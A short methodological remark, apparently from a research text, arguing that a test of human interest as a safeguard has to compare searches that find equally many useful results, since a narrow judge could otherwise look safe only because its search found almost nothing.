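A test of whether human interest works as a safeguard would also need to compare searches that find equally many useful results. Otherwise, a very narrow judge could look safe because its search found almost nothing.
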